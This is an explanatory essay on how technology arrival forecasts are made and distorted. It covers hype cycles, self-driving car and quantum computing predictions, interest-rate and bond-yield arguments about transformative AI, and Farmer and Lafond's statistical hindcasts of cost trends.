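In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) plot maturity on the horizontal axis and visibility on the vertical axis. Gartner now says the vertical axis measures expectations, but a technology whose failure is widely reported can be highly visible even when expectations for it are low.

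Gartner's analysts judge a technology's hype and maturity, then agree on where to place it on the curve. According to Linden and Fenn, hype counts for more in the early stages, when little is known about performance. The analysts look at stock market activity, media citations and enquiries from clients, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. But they draw the curve before they place any technology on it, so a dot in the trough means only that the analysts think enthusiasm has fallen, and isn't independent evidence that technologies go through troughs.

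The model also allows for many exceptions, which are real but make it hard to contradict. Linden and Fenn describe "fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, that skip the peak and the trough, and "phoenix" technologies, such as AI, that go through the cycle repeatedly. Others become obsolete or become part of other products.

A technology's position on the curve also doesn't imply a date. Linden and Fenn write that a fast technology crosses the curve in two to four years, a normal one in five to eight, and a slow one in one or two decades. Gartner says on its website that three to five years is common, while its analyst Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that cycles last 10 to 30 years.

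### How many technologies follow the curve

*Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) combined Gartner's energy and utilities reports from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. It compared Gartner's placements of three of them (tidal power, solar panels, and power plants that turn coal into gas before burning it) with counts of news articles and internet searches. The paper strongly criticised Gartner's approach and recommended basing it on a mathematical model. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and also found inconsistencies.

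In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's lists of emerging technologies. He counted more than 200 technologies, over 50 of which appeared in only one year's list. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, moved through the stages of Gartner's hype cycle in roughly the expected order.

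The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended his count. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through excitement and disappointment and then reach widespread use, and that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough don't come back. If the other four in ten all reach widespread use, about half of all technologies enter the trough. Some of the other half succeed without a bust, as cloud computing did in The Economist's view, though Mullany had counted it among the few that followed the curve.

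These counts probably exaggerate how many technologies fail. Some of those in the trough haven't had time to recover, and a technology can leave Gartner's list because it has a new name. For example, Linden and Fenn mention that parts of machine learning and statistics merged in the 1990s to become data mining. But even after a generous correction, far too few technologies would complete the full cycle for it to be a general rule, so a crash in enthusiasm is poor evidence that success will follow.

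### Gartner's labels as arrival estimates

Gartner labels each technology on its lists with an estimate of the time until it reaches the plateau: less than 2 years, 2 to 5, 5 to 10, or more than 10. It marks some "obsolete before plateau" instead. Because the milestone and the ranges stay roughly the same, readers can compare labels from different years.

Analysts can repeat a label for a few years without changing the arrival date they expect. If Gartner labels a technology "5 to 10 years" away in 2005, it expects arrival between 2010 and 2015. The same label in 2008 means 2013 to 2018, which overlaps with the first range, so the analysts may still have 2014 in mind. In 2011 the label would mean 2016 to 2021, which starts after the first range ends, so the expected date must have moved later.

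A forecast of "more than 10 years" has no upper limit, so repeating it can't show that the expected arrival date has moved later. Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017) quotes Mullany as saying that quantum computing was already more than a decade away in 2000 and probably still was when he wrote. It had the same label in 2012, according to SmartData Collective. Mullany lists quantum computing among the technologies that keep receding, but an analyst who expected it in 2040 all along would have chosen "more than 10 years" every time.

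The 1995 list was more clearly wrong about speech recognition. Mullany notes that it showed the technology as almost mature, yet maturity took decades longer. In 2003 Linden and Fenn still placed desktop speech recognition in the trough, although they put its use in call centres on the slope. As with fusion, the arrival date depended on which use of the technology counted.

### From promise to disappointment

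Gartner describes a pattern of enthusiasm but says little about why researchers and investors would repeat it. Sociologists who study expectations have proposed a mechanism, and Borup, Brown and colleagues introduced their field in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006). In *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), Brown and Michael argue that promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when it still needs funding but nobody has shown that it is useful.

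Harro van Lente, who helped to found the field, described how promises turn into requirements. Researchers say that a technology will soon be possible, and funders who believe them provide money, then want milestones and deadlines. If the researchers miss the deadlines, the funders feel misled and withdraw, much as happened to the US fusion programme. To raise new money, the researchers who remain need a new promise with a date close enough to interest a funder.

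This account explains why people make promises again after a disappointment, but it doesn't show how often they do. Brown wrote that people in the life sciences seem to be constantly buffeted between hype and disappointment, but he conceded that this picture might be exaggerated.

Promises also become more certain as they pass from one group to another. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) draws on his study of nuclear missile guidance systems to distinguish three groups. The people who build and test a technology are fairly uncertain about it because they know what can go wrong. Managers and users who are committed to it but don't do the technical work are the least uncertain. Outsiders and supporters of a rival technology are the most uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the middle group forms the dip that gives the trough its name.

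This suggests checking whether a forecast of an arrival date came from an engineer or from someone one step away, such as an investor or a company spokesman. An engineer may say "ten years, if the materials hold up", and a spokesman may repeat only "ten years". But MacKenzie's pattern is about confidence in how well a technology works, so applying it to dates is an extension. The AI record fits only loosely, because AGI researchers, who are closest to the work, gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. An early date can still be uncertain, though, and most of them published no range to show how certain they were.

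### How booms and busts average out

Suppose that forecasters predict a wait 30% shorter than the evidence supports during a boom, and 30% longer during a bust. The table applies this to two technologies. For the first, the evidence always supports a wait of 20 years from the date of the forecast, as it would with a known, constant hazard rate. For the second, it always supports arrival in 2040.

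| Year | Mood | Wait supported, constant case | Forecast | Wait supported, fixed date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Boom | 20 | 14 | 60 | 42 |
| 1990 | Bust | 20 | 26 | 50 | 65 |
| 2000 | Boom | 20 | 14 | 40 | 28 |
| 2010 | Bust | 20 | 26 | 30 | 39 |

In the constant case, the forecasts swing between 14 and 26 years but average 20. The waves of excitement and disappointment cancel out over the decades, and the average stays at 20 because the underlying wait doesn't change.

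If the arrival date is fixed, waves of publicity can hide real progress. Between 1980, a boom year, and 2010, a bust year, the actual wait halves from 60 years to 30, but the forecast wait falls only from 42 years to 39. Comparing one boom with another (42 and 28 years) or one bust with another (65 and 39 years) shows the progress more clearly.

Published forecasts won't average out as neatly, because people write more about a technology during a boom. If experts in the constant case publish 40 forecasts in each boom and 10 in each bust, those forecasts average 16.4 years, not 20. Experts will therefore seem more optimistic in old magazines than they were in a typical year.

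### Self-driving cars

Car and technology companies gave many dates for self-driving cars in the second half of the 2010s. These four are among the best known.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2015 | Complete autonomy | About 2017 | Tesla's cars still needed a driver's supervision |
| Ford, 2016 | Driverless cars in high volume for ride services | 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
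| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in large cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in 2025, with safety monitors in the cars |

Musk's first date was two years away, and his second, which he gave four years later, was one year away. Ford had also named a year, but when it closed Argo AI six years later, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, gave no date and said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off".

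Waymo, which began as a Google project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. The forecasts of arrival between 2017 and 2021 were off by only a few years if the milestone is a driverless taxi that the public can use somewhere. But many people understood the promise as a car that can drive itself almost anywhere, and by that standard the forecasts were wrong by at least five to nine years and possibly much more.

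The dates moved as the theory of hype predicts, but this doesn't show that publicity moved them. Image recognition improved quickly after 2012, so engineers had a reason for optimism, and by 2022 they had learned how hard unusual traffic situations were. The forecasters were also companies that wanted investors and customers. Their dates helped create the publicity, so it is hard to say which came first.

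### Internet traffic that "doubled every 100 days"

In the late 1990s, executives and journalists often repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce included the claim in a 1998 report on the digital economy. Doubling every 100 days means growing about 12.5-fold each year.

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman, at AT&T's research laboratory, checked the claim. Carriers kept most data about traffic on the main US networks private after the government closed its public network in 1995, so the two collected what they could. They estimated that traffic grew from about 16 terabytes in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996. That 92-fold increase meant traffic had doubled about every 112 days, so the claim had once been nearly right.

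By December 2000, however, Odlyzko's estimate was 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month, or 13 to 23 times the 1996 figure. Traffic had roughly doubled every year. If it had kept doubling every 100 days, as was popularly claimed, it would have grown about 25,000-fold in those four years, to about 37 million terabytes a month, more than 1,000 times Odlyzko's estimate.

The error had a large effect on estimated arrival dates. Suppose a telecoms company in 1997 wanted to know when it would need 1,000 times as much capacity, which is about ten doublings. It would need that much in less than three years, around 2000, if demand doubled every 100 days, but in ten years, around 2007, if demand doubled every year. According to The Economist, telecoms firms had invested billions in fibre-optic cables by the time the stock market crashed in 2000.

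This case is better evidence than self-driving cars because traffic can be measured separately from what people said about it. Growth slowed sharply after 1996 while the claim stayed the same, so continuing progress can't explain why people kept repeating it. The case still provides little evidence about experts in general, because many of those who repeated the figure were executives and officials who knew the data only secondhand, and the researchers who looked at the data rejected the figure.

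### Separating publicity from progress

After ChatGPT's release, AI researchers brought their median date for high-level machine intelligence forward by about 13 years. ChatGPT was a real advance and also attracted enormous publicity, so either could have caused the change. Sarma and colleagues think the trend towards earlier dates is more credible because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. This agreement would be strong evidence if the methods were independent, but survey respondents and people on prediction markets read the same news, and the models depend partly on investment, which publicity can increase.

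In principle, a researcher could estimate both effects with an equation such as ΔD = a + bP + cN, where ΔD is the change in the median date between two surveys, P is the measured improvement in performance and N is the change in news coverage. If publicity matters, c should differ from zero even with P in the equation. However, the four AI Impacts surveys provide only three changes, and an equation with three unknown coefficients can normally fit three changes exactly, whether or not publicity matters. More surveys would help, but performance and coverage tend to rise together, which makes their effects harder to separate. If their correlation is 0.9, estimating c with the same precision takes about five times as many observations as it would if they were unrelated.

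Events that change publicity without changing the technology would be more informative. Linden and Fenn mention that terrorist attacks can draw attention to technologies such as biometrics, which identifies people by their fingerprints or faces. An attack doesn't make fingerprint readers more accurate, so if experts then predict an earlier date for the readers to reach a stated accuracy, publicity has probably influenced them. The milestone has to be technical, because an attack could actually bring widespread use closer. Experts might also expect an attack to increase research funding, so the survey should ask them to assume constant funding.

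Researchers could also check whether estimates change when coverage fades. If the technology's performance holds up but estimates return to their earlier values, publicity is the more likely cause of the original shift. A more direct test would be an experiment in which all the experts see the same technical results, a randomly chosen half also read enthusiastic news stories, and both groups estimate an arrival date. Any difference beyond chance would be due to the stories, although an afternoon of reading is a weak substitute for years of coverage.

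## Share prices and arrival estimates

Publicity is hard to measure, but share prices show daily what investors will pay for a stake in companies developing a technology. In quantum computing, researchers also survey experts every year, so we can compare how much share prices and expert estimates of when the technology will arrive change.

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. This could let them solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers. But physical qubits are very error-prone, so engineers have to combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit.

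### Quantum shares in early 2025

In January 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told analysts that 15 years was probably early for "very useful" quantum computers, that 30 was probably late, and that many people would believe 20. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang just tanked quantum-computing stocks*, reported large falls in four companies' shares that Wednesday. In March, Huang invited quantum executives to an Nvidia event, and some of the shares fell again, according to Dyos (2025), in *Quantum-computing stocks fall again as Jensen Huang and other CEOs temper expectations*.

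| Company | Fall after Huang's remark, January | Fall on the day of the event, March |
|---|---|---|
| Rigetti Computing | 45% | 9.2% |
| Quantum Computing Inc. | 43% | – |
| IonQ | 39% | 9.3% |
| D-Wave Quantum | 36% | 18% |

D-Wave's chief executive, Alan Baratz, called Huang "dead wrong" in January and said that companies such as Mastercard were already using D-Wave's technology. The two men may have had different milestones in mind, since a machine can have paying customers long before it is "very useful". At the March event, Huang joked that he was the first chief executive to invite guests to explain why he was wrong, but he doesn't seem to have given a new date. Rigetti's chief executive, Subodh Kulkarni, then told the audience that his company's machines were "not good enough yet for practical use".

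A simple model can convert the January falls in share prices into changes in the expected arrival date. If a share's only value is a payment that investors will receive when the technology arrives, and they discount future money by 10% a year, a six-year delay cuts the share's value by 44% (1 − 1/1.1<sup>6</sup>). Under this model, Rigetti's fall would mean that investors postponed their expected arrival date by about six years in one day, although Huang had announced no new experimental result.

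The model explains the earlier rise even less well. Rigetti's shares had gained as much as 1,654% over the previous year. To account for that gain, investors would have had to bring their arrival estimates forward by 30 years, which is hard to believe. They may instead have become more confident that Rigetti would survive and win the market, or hoped to sell at a higher price.

### A yearly survey of quantum experts

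The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation, has published a survey of quantum experts every year since 2019. Its main question is how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours (Mosca and Piani, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, 2024). Such a machine could break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. Mosca and Piani work for evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum attacks, and they declare this as a possible conflict of interest.

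The experts choose one of seven probability ranges, from below 1% to above 99%, for each of the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years. The middle range runs from 30% to 70%. Mosca and Piani calculate a low average from the bottom of each chosen range and a high average from the top. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* gives the high average for 2023, and Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* gives the latest results.

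| Edition | Experts | Average chance within 10 years | Average chance within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | High figure 31% | – |
| 2024 | 32 | 19% to 34% | Low figure 39% |
| 2025 | 26 | 28% to 49% | 51% to 70% |

Part of the latest rise comes from a later end date, because "within 10 years" meant by 2034 in the 2024 edition and by 2035 in the 2025 edition. The 2024 low figures were 19% for 2034 and 39% for 2039, so a straight line between them gives 23% for 2035. The 2025 edition's low figure for 2035 is 28%. About four points of the nine-point rise therefore come from the later end date, and five from a change in the experts' answers.

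The median date on the low figures moved from about 2042 to about 2040 between the two editions, a small change compared with a share price falling by almost half in a day. In December 2024, a month before Huang spoke, the median on those figures was about 18 years away. Huang's estimate of 20 years was for a different milestone, but it should hardly have surprised anyone who had read the survey.

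The 2024 edition also compares all six surveys to date by calendar year, matching a ten-year forecast from 2019 with a five-year forecast from 2024. The probabilities for a given year were roughly the same from survey to survey, especially among the 14 experts who had answered every time. The expected date therefore stayed nearly fixed instead of receding as it does in the joke about fusion.

The estimates did dip in between, though, with the two surveys after 2021 giving lower probabilities for the mid-2030s than those from 2019 to 2021. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip partly to tighter venture capital and a pause in some research programmes, according to PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), a review by the security consultant Marin Ivezic.

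Ivezic exaggerates in warning that the average can change dramatically if two or three people in such a small group change their answers. If one of 26 experts moves from the 5–30% range to the 30–70% range, the high figure rises by only 1.5 points, so producing the latest 15-point rise would take about ten such moves. Changes in who answers are a bigger worry. Six fewer experts responded in 2025. If the six missing experts had all previously put the chance below 1%, their absence alone would raise the high figure from 34% to about 42%.

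### New results and official deadlines

The experts had technical reasons to bring their dates forward. On Google's Willow chip, a logical qubit kept its information more than twice as long as the best physical qubit. In May 2025 Craig Gidney estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than a million physical qubits, down from an estimate of 20 million in 2019. If the number of qubits in the best machines doubled every two years, a twentyfold cut in the requirement would save more than four doublings, or nearly nine years.

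The median date moved by only about two years. Experts may have thought the number of qubits was not the main obstacle, or may have already expected some progress of this kind. They may also have reacted too little to strong evidence, as people did in the experiments by Augenblick and his colleagues.

After the 2025 survey closed, other researchers reduced the requirement to below 100,000 physical qubits under aggressive assumptions. Some new work concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, another common form of encryption, which protects Bitcoin among other things. Shaw, chief analyst at the research company GQI, argues that quantum computers will break it much earlier than RSA-2048. The surveys ask about RSA-2048 every year, which makes their results comparable, but its date may no longer be the one that matters most for security. Still, *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to cryptocurrencies,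 finds that today's machines are far from able to break either kind of encryption.

Estimates for practical use have also moved earlier. Forrester's *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely* calls commercially meaningful results feasible within five years. Such results are a lower bar than Huang's "very useful" machines, so the forecast doesn't directly contradict his 20-year estimate.

Governments have set deadlines for replacing encryption that quantum computers could break. Ivezic reports that Canada wants its federal departments to convert high-priority systems by the end of 2031, and that the European Commission wants operators of critical infrastructure to finish by the end of 2030. These deadlines can fall years before the predicted arrival of such a computer, because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it once the computer exists. If data sent in 2030 must stay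 secret for ten years, its encryption has to be safe against any machine built before 2040. A 2030 deadline is therefore consistent with a predicted arrival date of 2040.

The deadlines might even delay the machine. Klaus Mølmer, a physicist at the University of Copenhagen, told Mosca and Piani that sponsors will have much less reason to pay for a computer that breaks today's encryption once the world has replaced it.

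### How a share price can change a date

Mosca and Piani write that the speed of development depends largely on funding, and a company's share price affects how much it can raise. Suppose a quantum company plans to sell 10 million new shares at $20 to pay for a $200 million machine. If a pessimistic forecast lowers the price by 45% to $11, the same sale raises $110 million. The company can sell about 18 million shares instead, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the business, or it can build the machine later, which helps make the forecast come true. An optimistic forecast can also help make itself come true by raising the share price, although money can't remove every technical obstacle.

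Listed companies also have a reason to publish roadmaps, which set dates for intermediate steps such as a certain number of logical qubits. Investors can check progress against a roadmap before the final product exists. Mosca and Piani find it somewhat encouraging that quantum companies keep reaching their roadmap milestones. But the companies chose those milestones and could have chosen ones they were confident of reaching.

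A pessimistic remark can be expensive for the person who makes it. An executive with $10 million in company shares would have lost $4.5 million in a fall like Rigetti's. More of the academics in the quantum survey now also have company roles, so more of them may have something to lose. Executives do sometimes make such remarks, as Kulkarni did in March. Huang told him not to give up yet and quickly moved to the next speaker. On the day he spoke, D-Wave's shares fell twice as far as Rigetti's, so we can't attribute the falls to his remark alone.

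Mosca and Piani also quote some experts anonymously, which makes it safer for the experts to be pessimistic. One put the odds of breaking RSA within ten years at "near-zero". Another wrote that sceptics should find much firmer grounds for their concerns or not express them.

### The interest-rate argument

A company's share price depends on its own prospects as well as on when the technology arrives. Government bonds don't have this problem. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued, first in an online essay and then in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that interest rates show whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

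1. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to die soon.
2. When people save less and want to borrow more, real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) rise.
3. Transformative AI would either make people much richer or, if its goals conflicted with ours, might kill everyone.
4. If investors expected it within 30 years, 30-year real interest rates would therefore be high today.
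5. They are not. The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

Chow and his colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors are badly wrong. They lean towards the first because anyone who knew better than the market could make a lot of money.

The first two steps correspond to the formula r = ρ + γg, where r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. The number ρ measures how much less people care about the future than the present, partly because they might not be alive then, and γ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption.

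Suppose someone spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $55,000 next year, so g is 10%. With γ = 1, an extra dollar is worth 1/50,000 to her now and 1/55,000 next year, or about 9% less. She will lend a dollar only if she gets back at least $1.10, plus about a cent for impatience if ρ is 1%, so the real interest rate she requires is 11%. If she expected growth of only 2%, the rate would be 3%. At the 30% growth that some economists associate with transformative AI, it would be 31%.

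In principle, bonds of different lengths could reveal an arrival date. Suppose investors are certain that growth will stay at 2% for 20 years and then jump to 10%. The ten-year rate stays at 3%, but average growth over 30 years is 4.7%, so the 30-year rate rises to about 5.7%.

Uncertainty about growth weakens the effect. If 2% and 30% growth over the next ten years are equally likely, average growth is 16%, but the ten-year interest rate is only about 10%, not the 17% that certain growth of 16% would give. A bond's payment is worth much more to people if growth is slow and they are still relatively poor, so the slow-growth case has more influence on the bond's price.

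The model by Chow and his colleagues allows for such uncertainty. Assuming no transformative AI, it gives a 30-year real interest rate of 2.8%, already above the actual 1.6%. The table shows how much different beliefs about transformative AI would add to the model's rate.

| Investors' belief | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
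| 45% chance by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

Real rates in Chow and his colleagues' data never rose above 5%, so their model implies that investors didn't expect transformative AI within ten years. The model can't distinguish a 10% chance of it by 2043 from no chance. The 30-year rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and his colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and monetary policy.

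### Objections to the argument

Chow and his colleagues argue that the price can reflect a view that few investors hold, as long as those investors have enough money. They could bet on higher rates by borrowing bonds, selling them and buying them back more cheaply. Chow and his colleagues estimate that a three-percentage-point rise in long-term rates would reduce the value of US government bonds by about $1 trillion.

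People who expect AI soon may not have enough money to move the bond market, and a bet on higher interest rates is hard to hold for years. A fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds loses about 20% of its value for each percentage point that rates rise, so someone betting against it gains roughly 60% if rates rise by three points. But if rates first fall by two points, they lose about 40% and may have to close the bet before rates rise. The bet also never pays if AI kills everyone without warning.

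A successful bet may pay out when the winner is already rich and has little use for the money. Borrowing money and spending it now avoids this problem, and Chow and his colleagues recommend it to philanthropists who expect AI soon. But few people can borrow at the government's rate.

A more damaging objection is that the gains from AI may be unequal. If most people expect to lose their wages, they have more reason to save, which pushes interest rates down. Chow and his colleagues answer that rates mostly reflect the wishes of people with wealth, and that growth of 30% would have to benefit nearly everyone. But in a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, most investors' fears matter more, and the rate on safe assets falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11% (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026).

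Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) had reached the opposite result a year earlier. In its model, a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much automated labour it will control, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. So we can't tell from theory alone whether rates should rise or fall when investors expect AI sooner. A rise would also be hard to interpret. The economist Tyler Cowen expects real rates to go up because an AI boom would need enormous investment, and companies might borrow for that even if the growth never came.

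### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how bond yields, the returns investors earn by holding bonds, change around news about AI. The 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Long-term US yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

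Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls with those around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates from the same years. For a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, falls this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. A second test, which shifts the bond data backwards and forwards in time, gives 8%. With a window of 30 days, the figures are 13% and 15%, so the evidence is suggestive rather than strong. Many of the windows in 2025 also overlap because the releases were so close together.

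They also separated good news from bad by checking whether the median date for general AI on Metaculus moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, which makes it more likely that AI news caused the falls.

The direction is the opposite of what Chow and his colleagues' argument predicts. On the same formula, with γ = 2, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 points a year or ρ by 0.098 points. A lower ρ would mean that investors saw less risk of extinction, or less chance of abundance so great that money stops mattering. Neither change is an obvious response to news that AI is progressing faster.

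Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including Maresca's unequal gains. Wealthy people who profit from AI may also put much of the money into safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* addresses the same puzzle and argues that AI growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fall when companies release models that only they can run, but rise when companies release models that anyone can download and run.

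If good news about AI lowers yields for any of these reasons, low interest rates don't show that investors expect AI to arrive late. The study supports the weaker claim that bond investors pay some attention to AI progress.

### Revenue as a signal

Forecasters can also look at what customers and investors spend on AI. Sarma and colleagues count investment as useful evidence because investors have money at stake. Revenue has the further advantage of coming from products that already exist.

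To estimate an arrival date from revenue, a forecaster has to decide how much human-level AI would earn. Suppose she chooses $9 trillion a year, and AI companies now earn $18 billion, three times as much as last year. Revenue then has to grow 500-fold, which takes 5.7 years if it keeps tripling each year and nine years if it only doubles. The target is rather arbitrary, but the result depends less on it than on the growth rate. Lowering the target to $900 billion, with revenue still tripling, shortens the wait from 5.7 years to 3.6.

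The growth rate may depend on expectations. Suppose $10 billion of the $18 billion comes from start-ups spending investors' money and $8 billion from customers who pay out of their own earnings, and that last year the figures were $1 billion and $5 billion. Total revenue tripled, but revenue from self-supporting customers grew by only 60%. At that rate, it would take 15 years to reach $9 trillion.

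The start-ups' payments partly reflect what their investors expect from AI. If those investors cite revenue growth as a reason to expect AI sooner, they are counting their own optimism as evidence. A forecaster can reduce this problem by separating revenue by where customers get their money, and by checking whether those customers keep buying when funding is scarce or prices rise.

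## Extrapolating a trend with a known error

Extending a revenue trend gives a single number of years, with no estimate of how wrong it might be. Forecasters can estimate the likely error when they extend a technology's cost trend, because dozens of other technologies have cost records that go back decades. They can pick a past year, extend the trend using only the data available at the time, and compare the result with what happened next. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made thousands of these hindcasts and derived a formula for how large the errors should be.

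The extrapolation starts from the general form of Moore's law, which says that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. The drift is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, or the slope of the trend line on a logarithmic scale. A drift of −0.10 multiplies the cost by e<sup>−0.10</sup>, or about 0.905, each year, a fall of 9.5%.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

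Real costs don't follow the line exactly, and a forecaster has to decide what a deviation means. The usual approach is to fit a straight line to all the data:

log cost in year t = a + μt + e(t)

Here μ is the drift and e(t) is that year's deviation, which has no effect on later years. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

log cost in year t = log cost in year t − 1 + μ + n(t)

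Here n(t) is a shock that becomes part of every later cost, because each year starts from where the last one ended.

Suppose a product costs $100, the drift is −0.10, and a shortage makes next year's cost 20% higher than expected, at $108.60 instead of $90.50. Someone who trusts the straight line expects the cost to return to it and reach $74 two years later. Under the random walk, the expected cost falls from $108.60 to $89 over the same two years.

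The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short spans. Its uncertainty is also more realistic, because shocks last and accumulate, making the forecast less certain with each year ahead. In a model where shocks fade and the trend line is known exactly, a forecast for 20 years ahead is as certain as one for next year.

### The forecast and its error

Farmer and Lafond forecast the log cost τ years ahead by adding τ times the estimated drift to the latest log cost. They estimate the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes in log cost, which requires m + 1 years of data. The costs in between cancel out, so only the first and last affect the estimate. If a cost fell from $100 to $60 in five years, the forecast for ten years later is two more falls of 40%, to $21.60.

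The expected squared error of the forecast, measured in log cost, is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. Each year adds a new one with variance K², so the total after τ years is τK², even if the forecaster knows the drift perfectly. The τ²/m comes from not knowing the drift. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ².

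The two sources of error are equal when the forecast span is as long as the record. For longer forecasts, the uncertain drift adds more error. The table gives the typical size of the error (the square root of the formula) in multiples of K.

| Forecast span | Based on 5 yearly changes | Based on 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 5.5 | 3.6 |
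| 20 years | 10.0 | 5.7 |

For a technology with K = 0.10, a 20-year forecast based on five changes has a standard deviation of 1.0 in log cost. The actual cost could easily be higher or lower than the forecast by a factor of 2.7. With 33 changes, that factor falls to about 1.8.

Forecasters also have to estimate K from the same data. If they measure errors in multiples of this estimate, the expected squared error grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five yearly changes and 1.07 for 33. The factor is infinite for three changes, so the formula needs at least four, or five years of costs.

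### 6,391 hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they used six years of data at a time to forecast the cost in every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 hindcasts.

A 10% error is more surprising for milk, whose cost barely fluctuates, than for computer memory. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's own estimated K, which let them combine all 53 technologies in a single test.

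The errors grew with the forecast span much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to autocorrelation, a tendency for one year's shock to carry over into the next. In their extended model, each yearly change includes that year's shock plus a fraction θ of the previous year's. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors closely matched the real ones for spans of 3 to 20 years, but were slightly too small for one and two years.

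They chose 0.63 for θ because it fitted the forecast errors. When they estimated θ directly from the cost records, the average was only about 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low to explain the errors. Most of the records are too short to measure θ reliably, so 0.63 could still be correct. But it may also include the effect of something else that increases errors, such as changes in the drift. The reason for the errors matters less than their size to a forecaster who only wants to know how wrong similar forecasts have been. It would matter more for a technology whose trend was unusually likely to change.

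The hindcasts also provide some evidence that past drift is a good guide. Errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond based their forecasts on more yearly changes, from 4 up to 16, roughly as one would expect if drifts were constant. If drifts changed often, old data would mislead, and forecasts based on only the last few years would do best.

Technologies that improved faster were also noisier.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | K |
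|---|---|---|
| Milk, US | 2% | 0.02 |
| Wind turbines, Denmark | 4% | 0.05 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 |

Farmer and Lafond had no reason to expect this. They suggest that investments in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

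### What the hindcasts leave out

The number 6,391 makes the test look larger than it is. Forecasts for 1985 made in 1970 and 1971 are affected by most of the same shocks, so they will usually have similar errors. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by simulating datasets with the same structure as the real one and checking how much the results varied by chance.

Long records also produce far more hindcasts than short ones. Milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 hindcasts, or about one in five. Giving every technology equal weight didn't change the overall results. But the evidence for long spans comes from few technologies, because only nine of the 53 records are long enough to test even one forecast 20 years ahead.

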